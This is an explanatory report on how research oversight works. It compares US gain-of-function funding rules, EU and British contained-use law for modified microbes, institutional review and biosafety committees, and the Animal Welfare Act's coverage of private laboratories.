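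The White House released the permanent rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, or re-creating an extinct one. Research counts as dangerous if it aims to produce one of these outcomes or carries a substantial risk of doing so, and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Federal agencies may not fund such research. They may fund research that only might meet this definition, but a single government-wide board must review it first.

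Unlike the select agent rules, the policy doesn't depend on a fixed list of pathogens. A project that makes seasonal influenza more dangerous could therefore fall under the ban. But the consequences still depend on the source of the money:

| Who does the research | Is dangerous gain-of-function work banned? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist using federal money | Yes | Assess the project, attest to the result, and stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have become dangerous |
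| A scientist using private money at an institution that receives federal life sciences funds | Not by this policy | The institution must identify the work and report it to its main federal funder every year |
| A company with no federal money | Not by this policy | None, though the government "strongly" encourages equivalent oversight |

The annual reports could give officials much more information about privately funded work at universities, but would not let them forbid it. Ignoring the advice may also count against a company that later seeks federal funding or contracts. That risk might influence a vaccine developer that hopes to sell to the government, but it will hardly worry a firm with other customers.

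An institution that takes federal money and breaks the rules can lose its current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly lied to get paid.

The review board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. A negative attestation is a scientist's written statement that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. If the board audited the full 25%, a false statement would have a one in four chance of being checked that year, which is a serious deterrent when the penalty is so large. But the board could audit far fewer, and the policy doesn't require auditors to visit laboratories.

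The policy mostly exempts purely computational research. A scientist may use software, including AI, to design a new pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a federally funded scientist proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI's use in biology.

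According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take further legislation. Re-creating an extinct virus, as the horsepox project did, is one of the seven outcomes, but a ban on federal funding would probably not have stopped that project because it was privately funded and carried out in Canada.

### Supporters and critics

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* emphasises that projects will now get independent assessments. This addresses a weakness in earlier oversight, since the panel that used to review the riskiest experiments saw only a handful and let almost all go ahead unchanged, according to Reason (2025). A 2024 policy would have left funding agencies to decide which projects needed extra scrutiny. The new board is more independent, but the funding agencies set it up and it can only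 make recommendations to them.

Many scientists object to the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, said agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government means to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology fears the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

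The tuberculosis projects support the complaint that the policy is vague. Scientists who develop drugs often need to study how bacteria become resistant, and resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes. Tuberculosis also spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is strange that it accounts for half of the suspended work. With a list of pathogens, these scientists would at least know whether their work was covered, whereas much now depends on how the agencies interpret the policy.

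Their interpretation is late. The policy called for the review board within 90 days and for guidance to institutions within 120 days, or by about 17 November 2026, but in early December there was no public sign of NIH's guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements, so scientists whose work stopped in mid-2025 were probably still waiting.

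### New conditions, same limits

The White House can now influence some private companies through grants to their customers. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that these suppliers must check both their customers and the sequences they order. A DNA company that wants to sell to American universities therefore has a strong reason to get certified, even if it takes no public money. A private laboratory without this funding can still buy from an uncertified supplier.

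Some experts want Congress to close such gaps. When the 2024 policy on risky pathogen research came out, specialists quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health argued that it should apply "regardless of funding source". Trump's order also called for a strategy for research without federal funding, and the July policy leaves that question to a working group.

NIH also plans to replace the Guidelines. Its August 2026 draft, which was open for comment until 19 October, would extend them to natural pathogens and other biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research. The new rules would still be a condition of funding (NIH, 2026), but in Cambridge they could also bind private companies. The city's ordinance automatically adopts changes to the Guidelines unless the health commissioner acts within 60 days. If NIH abolishes the Guidelines, the old version stays in force in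 the city.

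## How does Europe regulate genetic modification in private laboratories?

European law on genetic modification applies to whoever is responsible for the work, so a company in France or Germany can't avoid the rules by declining government money. In most of the United States, a company that takes no federal money can engineer bacteria without following the equivalent rules, the NIH Guidelines.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It applies from when an organism is modified until it is destroyed, in factories as well as laboratories. Its definition of a micro-organism includes viruses and cultured animal and plant cells.

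A directive requires each member state to pass its own law and choose an authority to enforce it. The European Community adopted the first version, Directive 90/219/EEC, in 1990 and gave governments until October 1991 to comply. That version treated small-scale research differently from industrial production. A 1998 amendment replaced this distinction with four risk classes. The 2009 directive made mostly editorial changes.

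The rules cover even a harmless modified yeast, whereas the US select agent programme covers only the organisms on its list. The rules exempt some microbes, including those altered only by mutagenesis (causing mutations with chemicals or radiation). The directive also provides for a list of modified microbes safe enough to exempt, but the list was blank when the EU published it.

### The company makes the first assessment

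Before starting, the company assesses the risks itself. It considers the microbe it will alter, the genes it will add, the carrier that takes those genes into the cell, and the organism that should result. It must check whether that organism could cause disease, make a disease untreatable, establish itself outdoors or pass its new genes to other species. It then considers the planned work, because infecting animals or growing the organism in large volumes can increase the danger.

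The assessment puts the activity into one of four classes, each with a matching level of containment. If the company is unsure which class applies, it must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for lighter ones.

| Class | Risk | Examples of laboratory precautions | When the work may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Easily cleaned benches, protective clothing, a steam steriliser on site | After the company has notified the authority about the premises; later class 1 projects need no notification |
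| 2 | Low | Restricted access, biohazard signs, treatment of waste to kill the organisms | Immediately after notification if the premises already qualify for class 2 or higher; otherwise after 45 days, unless the authority objects |
| 3 | Moderate | A separate laboratory that staff can seal and fumigate, with filtered exhaust air for organisms that spread through the air | Only with written consent; the authority must decide within 45 days if the premises already have consent for that class or higher, and otherwise within 90 |
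| 4 | High | Entry through an airlock, a shower and full change of clothes, filters on incoming and outgoing air | As for class 3 |

A company waiting to start class 2 work can go ahead after 45 days if the authority has not responded. For class 3 or 4 work, it must wait for an answer, even if the authority misses its deadline.

This system focuses officials' attention on the riskier work, but it relies heavily on companies to classify their projects honestly. The authority checks the class of every project it is notified about. But once a company has notified its premises, it can put a new project in class 1 and keep the assessment on file without notifying the authority. If the project belongs in class 3, the authority may not find out until it inspects the laboratory or asks for the records.

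### A start-up that moves to riskier work

Suppose a start-up in Lyon engineers baker's yeast to make a vaccine ingredient and classifies the work as class 1. Before using its laboratory for the first time, it sends the authority a description of the premises and the work, the names and training of the people in charge of safety, a summary of its risk assessment and its plans for waste. The directive sets no waiting period for class 1, so the company can begin once it has sent this notification. It can later start other class 1 projects without notifying the authority again.

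Two years later, the company wants to modify the bacterium that causes tuberculosis to test new drugs. This would normally be class 3 work. The company already has a notified building, but it needs a different kind of laboratory there. Because tuberculosis spreads through the air, the company must filter the air that leaves the room and keep the room at lower pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in when someone opens the door.

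The company sends a new notification on 1 September. This time it must include the whole risk assessment, the source and purpose of the added genes, the volumes the company will grow, a description of the installation and any plans for preventing accidents. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must be an emergency plan before work begins.

Because the building has only ever qualified for class 1, the authority has 90 days to decide, until 30 November. Any time it spends waiting for information it has requested doesn't count. If it asks about the ventilation and the company takes 20 days to reply, the deadline moves to 20 December. The yeast work can continue in the meantime. Once the company has consent and has met any conditions, it can expect a decision on its next class 3 project within 45 days.

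The authority can refuse consent, move the project to a higher class, or allow it only for a limited time. It can suspend or end the work later if new information changes its view of the risk. The company must report any change that could significantly affect safety. If bacteria escape and could cause harm, the company must immediately tell the authority what happened, how much escaped and what it has done in response. The government then has to alert any other member state that the accident could affect.

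American companies worried that sending their plans to NIH would expose trade secrets. In the European Union, a company can ask for confidentiality if it justifies the request. Some facts must stay public, including where the work takes place, the general characteristics of the organism and the foreseeable harm. A competitor could therefore learn that the start-up works on tuberculosis, but not necessarily how it alters the bacterium.

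### How Great Britain enforces the rules

The directive requires inspections but leaves penalties to national governments. Great Britain implemented it through *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* and kept those regulations after leaving the EU. They forbid class 3 and 4 work without written consent. Unlike the directive, they also cover genetically modified plants and animals, but only for risks to human health.

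The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, handles notifications and charges a fee for them. Under the 2014 regulations, a laboratory that already qualifies for class 2 or higher can begin a new class 2 project as soon as it receives an acknowledgement.

Ministers made the rules partly under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, so HSE can use the powers it has over any workplace. Its inspectors can enter a laboratory, examine it and take samples. If they find a breach, they can issue an improvement notice, which gives the company a deadline to fix the problem. If they believe an activity risks serious personal injury, they can issue a prohibition notice and stop it without going to court first. HSE can also prosecute. A company convicted of a serious breach faces an unlimited fine, and an individual can go to prison for up to two years.

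These powers suit private research better than the power to withdraw a grant, because a company with no public funding would still have to obey a prohibition notice. HSE can also stop one dangerous experiment without closing the rest of the laboratory.

The effectiveness of European enforcement is harder to judge because the directive does not require anyone to publish the number of inspections, refusals or accidents. The US select agent programme, by contrast, reports its inspections and releases every year. Member states must send the Commission a summary of their class 3 and 4 notifications every year and a report on their experience every three years. The Commission must publish a summary of the three-yearly reports. It also keeps a register of accidents, which it must share with member states but is not required to publish.

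### The leak at Pirbright

When foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007, the government had already licensed the work there. The virus was not genetically modified, so the contained-use rules did not apply to it. Instead, the site's two occupants, the public Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine maker Merial, held separate licences under an order on dangerous animal pathogens. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) issued the licences and inspected the site.

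Merial treated its waste chemically before releasing it into the drains, and a second treatment further along was meant to kill any virus that remained. The virus probably leaked from defective pipes between the two stages. The institute, Merial and Defra had known for years that the drains needed work, but had not settled who would pay.

Each licence covered one occupant's work, but both occupants depended on the same pipes, so the licences did not cover a danger that had little to do with the design of any experiment. Better risk assessments might not have helped much, because the people responsible already knew about the drains. They needed a regulator willing to stop the work until somebody repaired the drains.

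Defra was poorly placed to do this because it also paid for much of the institute's research. After an independent review by Sir Bill Callaghan, a former chairman of the Health and Safety Commission, HSE took over inspection and enforcement for animal pathogens. This removed the conflict of interest from inspections and meant that one regulator inspected both modified and unmodified organisms.

Both the public institute and the private company at Pirbright had licences when the virus escaped, so covering private companies is not enough to prevent escapes. This was one accident, though, and it does not show that licensing generally fails.

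### Do the rules hold back research?

There is little direct evidence that the contained-use rules slow European research. When Britain merged its older regulations into the 2014 version, an impact assessment published by HSENI, the Northern Irish safety regulator, estimated that businesses would save a net total of about £110,000 a year. That is a small sum for a whole industry, but it measures only the saving from the merger, and the remaining rules could still place a much larger burden on laboratories through staff time, equipment and delays.

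The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper supporting its proposed reforms, says that European biotechnology companies are held back by fragmented research networks, a shortage of finance and "complex regulatory pathways". Those pathways run from laboratory to market and include clinical trials and product approvals, so the claim doesn't show how much the contained-use rules contribute.

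The biotechnology industry wants the current rules changed. *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026), from the European trade association EuropaBio, calls for a single regulation covering both contained use and deliberate release into the environment. EuropaBio thinks this would encourage investment at every stage of development while keeping current safety standards. The association represents companies that would benefit, so its proposal is better evidence of what they want than of how much research the current rules have prevented.

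The time limits suggest that delays should be modest for most work. A laboratory that already qualifies for class 2 can begin another class 2 project immediately, and the longest wait for a decision is 90 days, plus any pauses. By comparison, the NRC took about 26 months to give Kairos a construction permit for its test reactor. But a small company may also have to build an expensive laboratory before it can start class 3 work.

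### Reform has focused on products

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025 as a regulation and a directive. Neither appears to amend the contained-use directive. The *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change the separate rules on selling modified microbes for release into the environment, for example in fertilisers or to clean up pollution. It would make approvals permanent and create a faster route for low-risk organisms. The Commission argues that companies can develop new microbes so quickly that a slow approval may come after the product is obsolete.

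The proposal uses the contained-use directive's definition of a micro-organism but excludes animal and plant cells in culture. Laboratories working with such cells in modified form would still have to follow the contained-use rules.

EU ministers agreed their position on the Biotech Act directive in June 2026, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). The European Parliament followed in November. Save Our Seeds, which campaigns against looser rules, reports in *GM microbes* (2026) that Parliament wants to keep environmental monitoring for all approved microbes and review each approval after ten years. Negotiators planned to meet for the first time on 7 December.

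The main regulation could still affect some research indirectly. *Biotech Act*, published by Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of genetic engineering, reports that the proposal would allow a special category for gene and cell therapies containing modified organisms that pose little or no risk. Some countries treat trials of these therapies as contained use, so companies there might face less paperwork.

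A larger change could come in a second Biotech Act, which EuropaBio wants to include its proposed single regulation. The European Commission said it would turn to biotechnology beyond health in 2026. If the Commission accepts EuropaBio's idea, it will have to decide whether private laboratories should still need consent before starting class 3 and 4 work.

Britain is also trying to speed up regulation of engineering biology, an early priority for its Regulatory Innovation Office. The UK government has announced measures that include a fund for testing new regulatory approaches and help for food regulators in assessing products made by precision fermentation, which uses microbes to produce ingredients. These measures do not remove the duty to get consent for class 3 and 4 work.

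## Do review committees inside research institutions work?

In Europe, a government authority decides whether a company may begin its riskier work on modified microbes. US law instead leaves many decisions about research to a committee that the research institution appoints or pays. Under this system of delegated review, the government sets the review criteria and the committee's make-up, the committee approves or rejects each study, and federal officials inspect some committees.

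Delegating review to committees saves the government a great deal of work. More than 21,000 registered clinical studies were recruiting people in the United States in October 2022, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), and reading every study plan in detail would take a huge staff. But a committee may be lenient with its colleagues or paying clients.

The best-known committees are institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Congress first required them for some federally funded research in 1974. Two years earlier, the Associated Press had revealed how the US Public Health Service treated the subjects of its long-running syphilis study at Tuskegee, Alabama. The service had never offered penicillin, the standard treatment since 1943, to the infected men, who were all African American.

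### How a board reviews a study

An IRB has at least five members from varied backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. A member with a conflict of interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the decision.

The researcher sends the board a detailed plan, called a protocol, and the form that volunteers will sign. The board may approve the study only if it finds that:

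- the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects;
- the remaining risks are reasonable, given the expected benefits and the importance of what the study could teach;
- the researchers will choose subjects fairly, and not just because they are easy to recruit or manipulate;
- volunteers will get enough clear information to decide whether to take part;
- the researchers will protect subjects' privacy and data.

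The board can also demand changes to a study or reject it, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a rejection. For studies with more than minimal risk, a majority of members, including a non-scientist, must meet. One experienced member can approve many low-risk studies alone, and some research, such as anonymous surveys, needs no review.

After approving a study, the board must review it at least once a year if it is one of the riskier ones, and researchers need the board's agreement before they change the protocol. The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

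A board mostly learns about a study from the people running it. GAO interviewed 11 organisations that operate IRBs. Four of the five boards affiliated with research institutions took part in routine visits to research sites, but only two of the six independent boards did. Two of the other independent boards relied on the study's sponsor to report violations.

### Why the rules reach private drug trials

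Two sets of federal rules require IRB review. The first, the Common Rule, applies to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or one of 19 other federal departments and agencies supports. An institution that wants HHS money for research on people must sign an assurance that it will comply. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can suspend the assurance, which stops the institution's federally funded human research.

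An NIH grant brings all of an institution's recombinant DNA work under NIH's rules, but a federal grant does not bring all of its human research under the Common Rule. OHRP oversees only the studies that HHS supports, unless the institution has volunteered to apply the rule to all its human research.

The second set, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applies to trials of drugs, medical devices and other products the agency regulates, whoever pays for them. Suppose a private company wants to test a new arthritis drug. Federal law generally forbids it to ship an unapproved drug to clinics, so the company applies to FDA for an exemption. FDA has 30 days to object, and the trial also needs an IRB's approval. FDA can halt the trial later if it looks too dangerous.

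To sell a new drug, a company must submit its trial results to FDA and get its permission. FDA may disregard results from a trial that no institutional review board reviewed, so a company that skipped review could spend years collecting evidence it cannot use. This gives the company a strong commercial reason to comply, even if it never expects an inspection. The incentive is weaker for anyone who does not plan to sell a product in the United States.

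The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to some simplified cases.

| Study | Common Rule | FDA rules | Does federal law require an IRB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university tests memory training with an NIH grant | Yes | No | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| A company pays a private clinic to test its new drug | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hospital tests an unapproved heart device with NIH money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
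| A private clinic pays for its own trial of a new operation, using no experimental product | No | No | No |
| A social media company experiments on its users | No | No | No |

Facebook ran an experiment of the last kind in January 2012. For a week it changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some people fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word in a thousand. Facebook had not asked these users for specific consent, and many people were angry when a scientific journal published the study in June 2014.

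Two of the three authors had worked on the study while at Cornell University. Cornell's IRB decided it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it for its own purposes and the university's researchers had used only the results. The journal's editor later expressed concern about the lack of consent but acknowledged that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule. Facebook set up an internal review process that autumn and chose the rules and reviewers itself.

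Some states regulate human research that federal rules don't cover. New York and Virginia require committees to review certain research of this kind, and since 2002 Maryland has required anyone doing research on human subjects there to follow the federal rules, regardless of funding. Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued that Facebook had broken the Maryland law and asked the state's attorney general to act. The state does not appear to have sued.

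### Boards for hire

In 1981 the FDA extended its requirement for review by an institutional review board (IRB) to research outside institutions, such as in doctors' private offices. Researchers there had no board of their own, so independent IRBs formed to review their studies. These boards are not affiliated with any organisation that conducts or sponsors research, but many charge fees and make a profit.

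Independent boards make up about 2% of US boards, but GAO found that the share of experimental drug research they reviewed rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by disrupting universities and hospitals. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021, so they reviewed roughly 44% of all the drug research in FDA's data.

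Speed is part of the appeal of independent boards. Two of them told GAO they took about three weeks from submission to final approval, while two affiliated boards took about 18 weeks. Four boards are too few to show how large the difference usually is, but many of the experts GAO interviewed also thought independent boards were faster. Independent boards meet more often and can pay their members, whereas university boards rely largely on volunteers with other jobs.

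A company that can choose its review board can look for a lenient one. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, reports that some experts see boards backed by private equity as beholden to clients and investors. Most of the experts GAO interviewed were concerned about the emphasis on profit or speed. Several boards try to separate reviews from the commercial side of the business by barring members from owning shares in the company that runs the board and keeping salespeople out of meetings. Federal rules cover individual members' conflicts of interest but don't require this separation.

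GAO had already tested the system undercover. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They gave the device features that FDA guidance treats as a significant risk, then sent the protocol to three real independent boards.

Two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, thought the device "probably very safe" and approved the study unanimously. It had accepted a false claim that FDA had cleared the device, though a search of FDA's public database would have cast doubt on the claim. It had also asked the company to rewrite the consent form so that a ten-year-old could read it.

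The investigators also invented a review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol and asked for permission to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency. HHS also registered the board and accepted an assurance from the fake device company, whose only address was a mailbox. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true, and three employees were handling about 600 applications a month.

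GAO's test shows that a dishonest company could shop around for a board, since it needed only one approval. The test does not show how often boards approve bad studies, because GAO picked the three real boards partly for their light initial paperwork. According to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*, Coast said it discovered the fraud itself, but it had already approved the study by then. Coast agreed to stop taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

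### Two deaths at leading universities

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder when he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In September 1999, doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He died four days later. An institutional review board (IRB), the FDA and an NIH advisory committee had all reviewed the trial.

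FDA found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers and that Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been above the protocol's limit when they treated him. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar treatment. The university and the head of its gene therapy institute, James Wilson, both had financial interests in Genovo, a company that could profit from the research. FDA halted the institute's trials in January 2000. The university later paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

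The failure to report went well beyond Pennsylvania. When NIH asked other researchers about trials using the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. Its rules required researchers to report such events to NIH promptly, but they had done so for only 39. A board has to be told about such events before it can stop a dangerous trial.

In 2001, researchers studying asthma at Johns Hopkins University asked healthy volunteers to inhale hexamethonium, a chemical that doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure. One volunteer, a 24-year-old laboratory technician named Ellen Roche, suffered lung failure and died that June. Papers from the 1950s had linked the drug to lung damage, but neither the lead researcher nor the review board had found them.

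In July OHRP suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, more than 2,000 studies. It found that the university's boards had approved most new protocols without discussing each one at a full meeting. Hopkins agreed to reforms and OHRP began lifting the suspension within days, though many studies needed a new review before they could fully resume.

The sanction was powerful because Hopkins received more NIH money than any other university. But it also interrupted research unrelated to asthma or hexamethonium. NIH had avoided such broad punishment in Martin Cline's case 20 years earlier.

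### Who inspects the boards?

The FDA inspected review boards 1,599 times in fiscal years 2010 to 2021, covering roughly 13% of board organisations a year. It found problems serious enough for official action in 68 inspections, or 4%. OHRP completed only 88 inspections in the same 12 years, but they were more thorough. An FDA inspector typically reads up to three protocols, while an OHRP team of eight to ten people examines the records of 30 to 50 studies and watches one or two board meetings.

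In 52% of its 29 routine inspections, OHRP found that the board itself had broken the rules. That figure includes any violation, while FDA's 4% includes only serious cases, so the two are not directly comparable. But they suggest that FDA's short inspections miss some problems.

FDA's figures give some support to the suspicion of commercial boards. Official action followed 7% of inspections of independent boards and 10% of inspections of "private" boards, GAO's category for boards affiliated with businesses, research foundations and similar bodies. But FDA does not choose which boards to inspect at random, and a board can seriously violate the rules without a patient being injured.

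FDA and OHRP rarely impose restrictions. Over the 12 years, FDA ordered eight boards to stop or limit some of their work, and OHRP did not restrict any board or institution. GAO also found that both agencies used unreliable data when choosing which boards to inspect. For example, one organisation with eight boards had reported the total number of protocols reviewed by all eight as the number for each board.

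Neither agency has assessed how well boards protect people, which is the bigger gap in the evidence. There is no accepted way to measure this, and whether anyone is injured in a trial doesn't reliably show how careful the review was. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS and FDA find ways to evaluate the boards' effectiveness and assess each year whether they were inspecting enough boards, and HHS agreed.

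Since then OHRP has lost most of its staff. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reported in June 2025 that the office had about 10 people, down from about 40 at full strength. PureSource News gave the same number in 2026 and said the office had gone about a year without directors for policy, compliance and education. HHS also abolished the outside committee that advised it on protecting research subjects, effective 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*.

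One serious case can take up much of this small office's time. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. It later found wider failures in how the institute's board reviewed research. Lisa Buchanan, who then ran OHRP's compliance division, said in a news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society that the investigation took up 60% to 70% of the division's time.

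The cuts to OHRP matter most for publicly funded research, because FDA oversees most private drug trials. FDA also announced about 3,500 job cuts in 2025. HHS said these would spare inspectors and the staff who review drugs and devices, but losing support staff can also reduce the number of inspections.

### Biosafety committees

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) review research with recombinant or synthetic DNA under the NIH Guidelines. An IBC is mainly concerned with laboratory workers and the neighbourhood, whereas an IRB protects the people in a study. An IBC must have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the local community.

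The committee decides how much containment an experiment needs and checks the laboratory, procedures and staff training. It also adopts plans for spills and accidents. The institution must report significant accidents to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.

Outsiders have long suspected that some institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) do little actual reviewing. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of them for their minutes. Many did not supply useful minutes, and some had apparently not met for years. When NIH began its biosafety reforms in 2025, it suggested that institutions check whether their IBCs get as much support as their human research boards and animal care committees.

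Public records can expose what an institution does not report. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, during select agent research. The university reported it only in 2007, after the Sunshine Project had asked for documents. CDC suspended the university's select agent work, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. Texas A&M had to answer records requests under state law because it is a public university, a requirement that would not apply to a private company.

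Since 1 June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting online, and it now publishes the names of committee members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Institutions previously had to provide minutes only on request. They may still redact some information. WCG, one of the commercial companies that run some of these committees, began posting its clients' minutes on its own website. NIH told WCG that the institutions must post the minutes themselves, according to WCG's *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website* (2026).

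Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) show both the value and the limits of making such records public. At a meeting in June 2025, the chair declared a conflict of interest as lead researcher on the protocol under discussion. The minutes record seven people present and, at the end, eight votes in favour. The discrepancy may be only a clerical slip, but nobody outside the university would have noticed it before the minutes were public.

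NIH's proposed replacement for the Guidelines, set out in its *Request for Comment* (2026), would require institutions to publish their incident reports and get NIH's approval of their biosafety arrangements every four years. Currently they only register their committees and update the details each year. The proposal would also let a single committee member approve lower-risk work, such as experiments with well-characterised cell lines.

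Laboratories that expect bad publicity may report less if incident reports are published. The draft tries to address this with a separate, confidential system for near misses. NIH could not use these voluntary reports to punish an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) planned for a final policy in autumn 2026.

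### Are insiders the right judges?

The best argument for local committees is that their members know the institution and its research. A federal official may not know that a laboratory's ventilation is unreliable or that its new technician has never handled infected animals. NIH's draft relies on this "local knowledge" when it allows an IBC to demand stricter precautions than NIH requires. Insiders can also advise a colleague before the plans are fixed.

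But insiders may not use what they know. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions. Among those who said they had conflicts of interest, 20% did not always disclose them to the board, down from 45% in 2005, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. Members reported this about themselves, so the true figures may be higher.

A review board can lack expertise that its institution has. Johns Hopkins had plenty of lung specialists, yet its board missed the literature on hexamethonium. The researcher proposing an experiment usually knows the most about it, but also has the strongest interest in getting it approved.

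Other critics think the boards are too strict, or strict about the wrong things. A study of 263 government, hospital and university boards found that university boards took an average of 44 days to approve research that needed a full board meeting. Inspectors may encourage boards to worry too much about paperwork, since the FDA most often complained in its letters to boards about inadequate minutes and missing written procedures.

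In 2007 OHRP objected to a project in which Michigan hospitals used a simple checklist to prevent catheter infections. The project had sharply reduced infections, but Hopkins, which led the research, had decided that it did not need full IRB review. The hospitals stopped collecting data until OHRP relented in February 2008, and the interruption does not appear to have protected any patients.

A review committee can be both bureaucratic and lax. Coast's board insisted on a readable consent form for a device that did not exist, but never asked for proof of the animal tests. Stricter paperwork would not have helped much. The other two boards did better because they asked for the test results and a diagram of the surgery. People who know the field are more likely to think of asking for these.

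This is a good reason to have insiders review a study first, but not to make their decision final. FDA scientists can stop a drug trial that a board chosen by the company has approved. The July 2026 policy on pathogen research also adds a second reviewer. A second reviewer helps most when the first has missed a problem or had a reason to overlook it, and less when nobody yet understands the danger, as in the TGN1412 trial.

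## What does the Animal Welfare Act require of private laboratories?

Animal research in the United States also has two layers of oversight. Under the Animal Welfare Act, a laboratory must appoint its own committee to approve experiments, and Department of Agriculture inspectors visit without warning. Both requirements apply even if a company takes no federal money. But the department has much less power over animal research than FDA has over drug trials, because it has no discretion to refuse a laboratory's registration and its inspectors may not interrupt an experiment.

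### Which laboratories must register

Congress passed the Act in 1966, largely because people were stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. The law regulated the trade in animals, so it covered private buyers from the start. *7 USC 2132* defines a research facility as any organisation or person that uses live animals in research, or intends to, and either buys or transports them in commerce or receives federal funds for the work. A company that orders rabbits from a breeder in another state therefore has to register, even if it receives no federal funds. The 1966 law applied only to laboratories using dogs or cats, and Congress extended it to other warm-blooded animals in 1970.

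The Act excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, and all fish and reptiles. Congress wrote the exclusion for rats, mice and birds into the statute in 2002, after the Department of Agriculture settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start regulating them. The laboratory veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated in 2021 that rats and mice make up over 99% of the mammals in US research, according to AAVS's *Support the Better CARE for Animals Act!*, a campaign page by opponents of animal experiments. Carbone extrapolated from a sample of large institutions, so the share is uncertain, but even a much lower share would leave most laboratory animals outside the Act.

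A start-up that works only with laboratory mice and takes no federal money does not have to register under the Animal Welfare Act. A university with NIH grants must follow a separate federal policy that does cover mice, so the gap in federal oversight is widest in private research.

### What a registered laboratory must do

A company that wants to test a glaucoma drug on 40 rabbits first registers with APHIS, the agency that also helps run the select agent programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025), the company may ask for an inspection before it registers but does not need one. Research facilities have not had to renew their registration since 2021. In 2014 APHIS could process an application in four or five days, whereas a company that wants to work with select agents may wait years.

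The company must appoint an animal care committee of at least three people. One must be a veterinarian with experience of laboratory animals, and another must have no other connection to the company. The researcher must tell the committee why the work needs live animals, how many it needs, and how the team will limit their pain and eventually kill them. The researcher must also look for alternatives to any painful procedure and assure the committee that the experiment does not needlessly repeat earlier work. The committee can demand changes or refuse approval, and managers cannot overrule a refusal.

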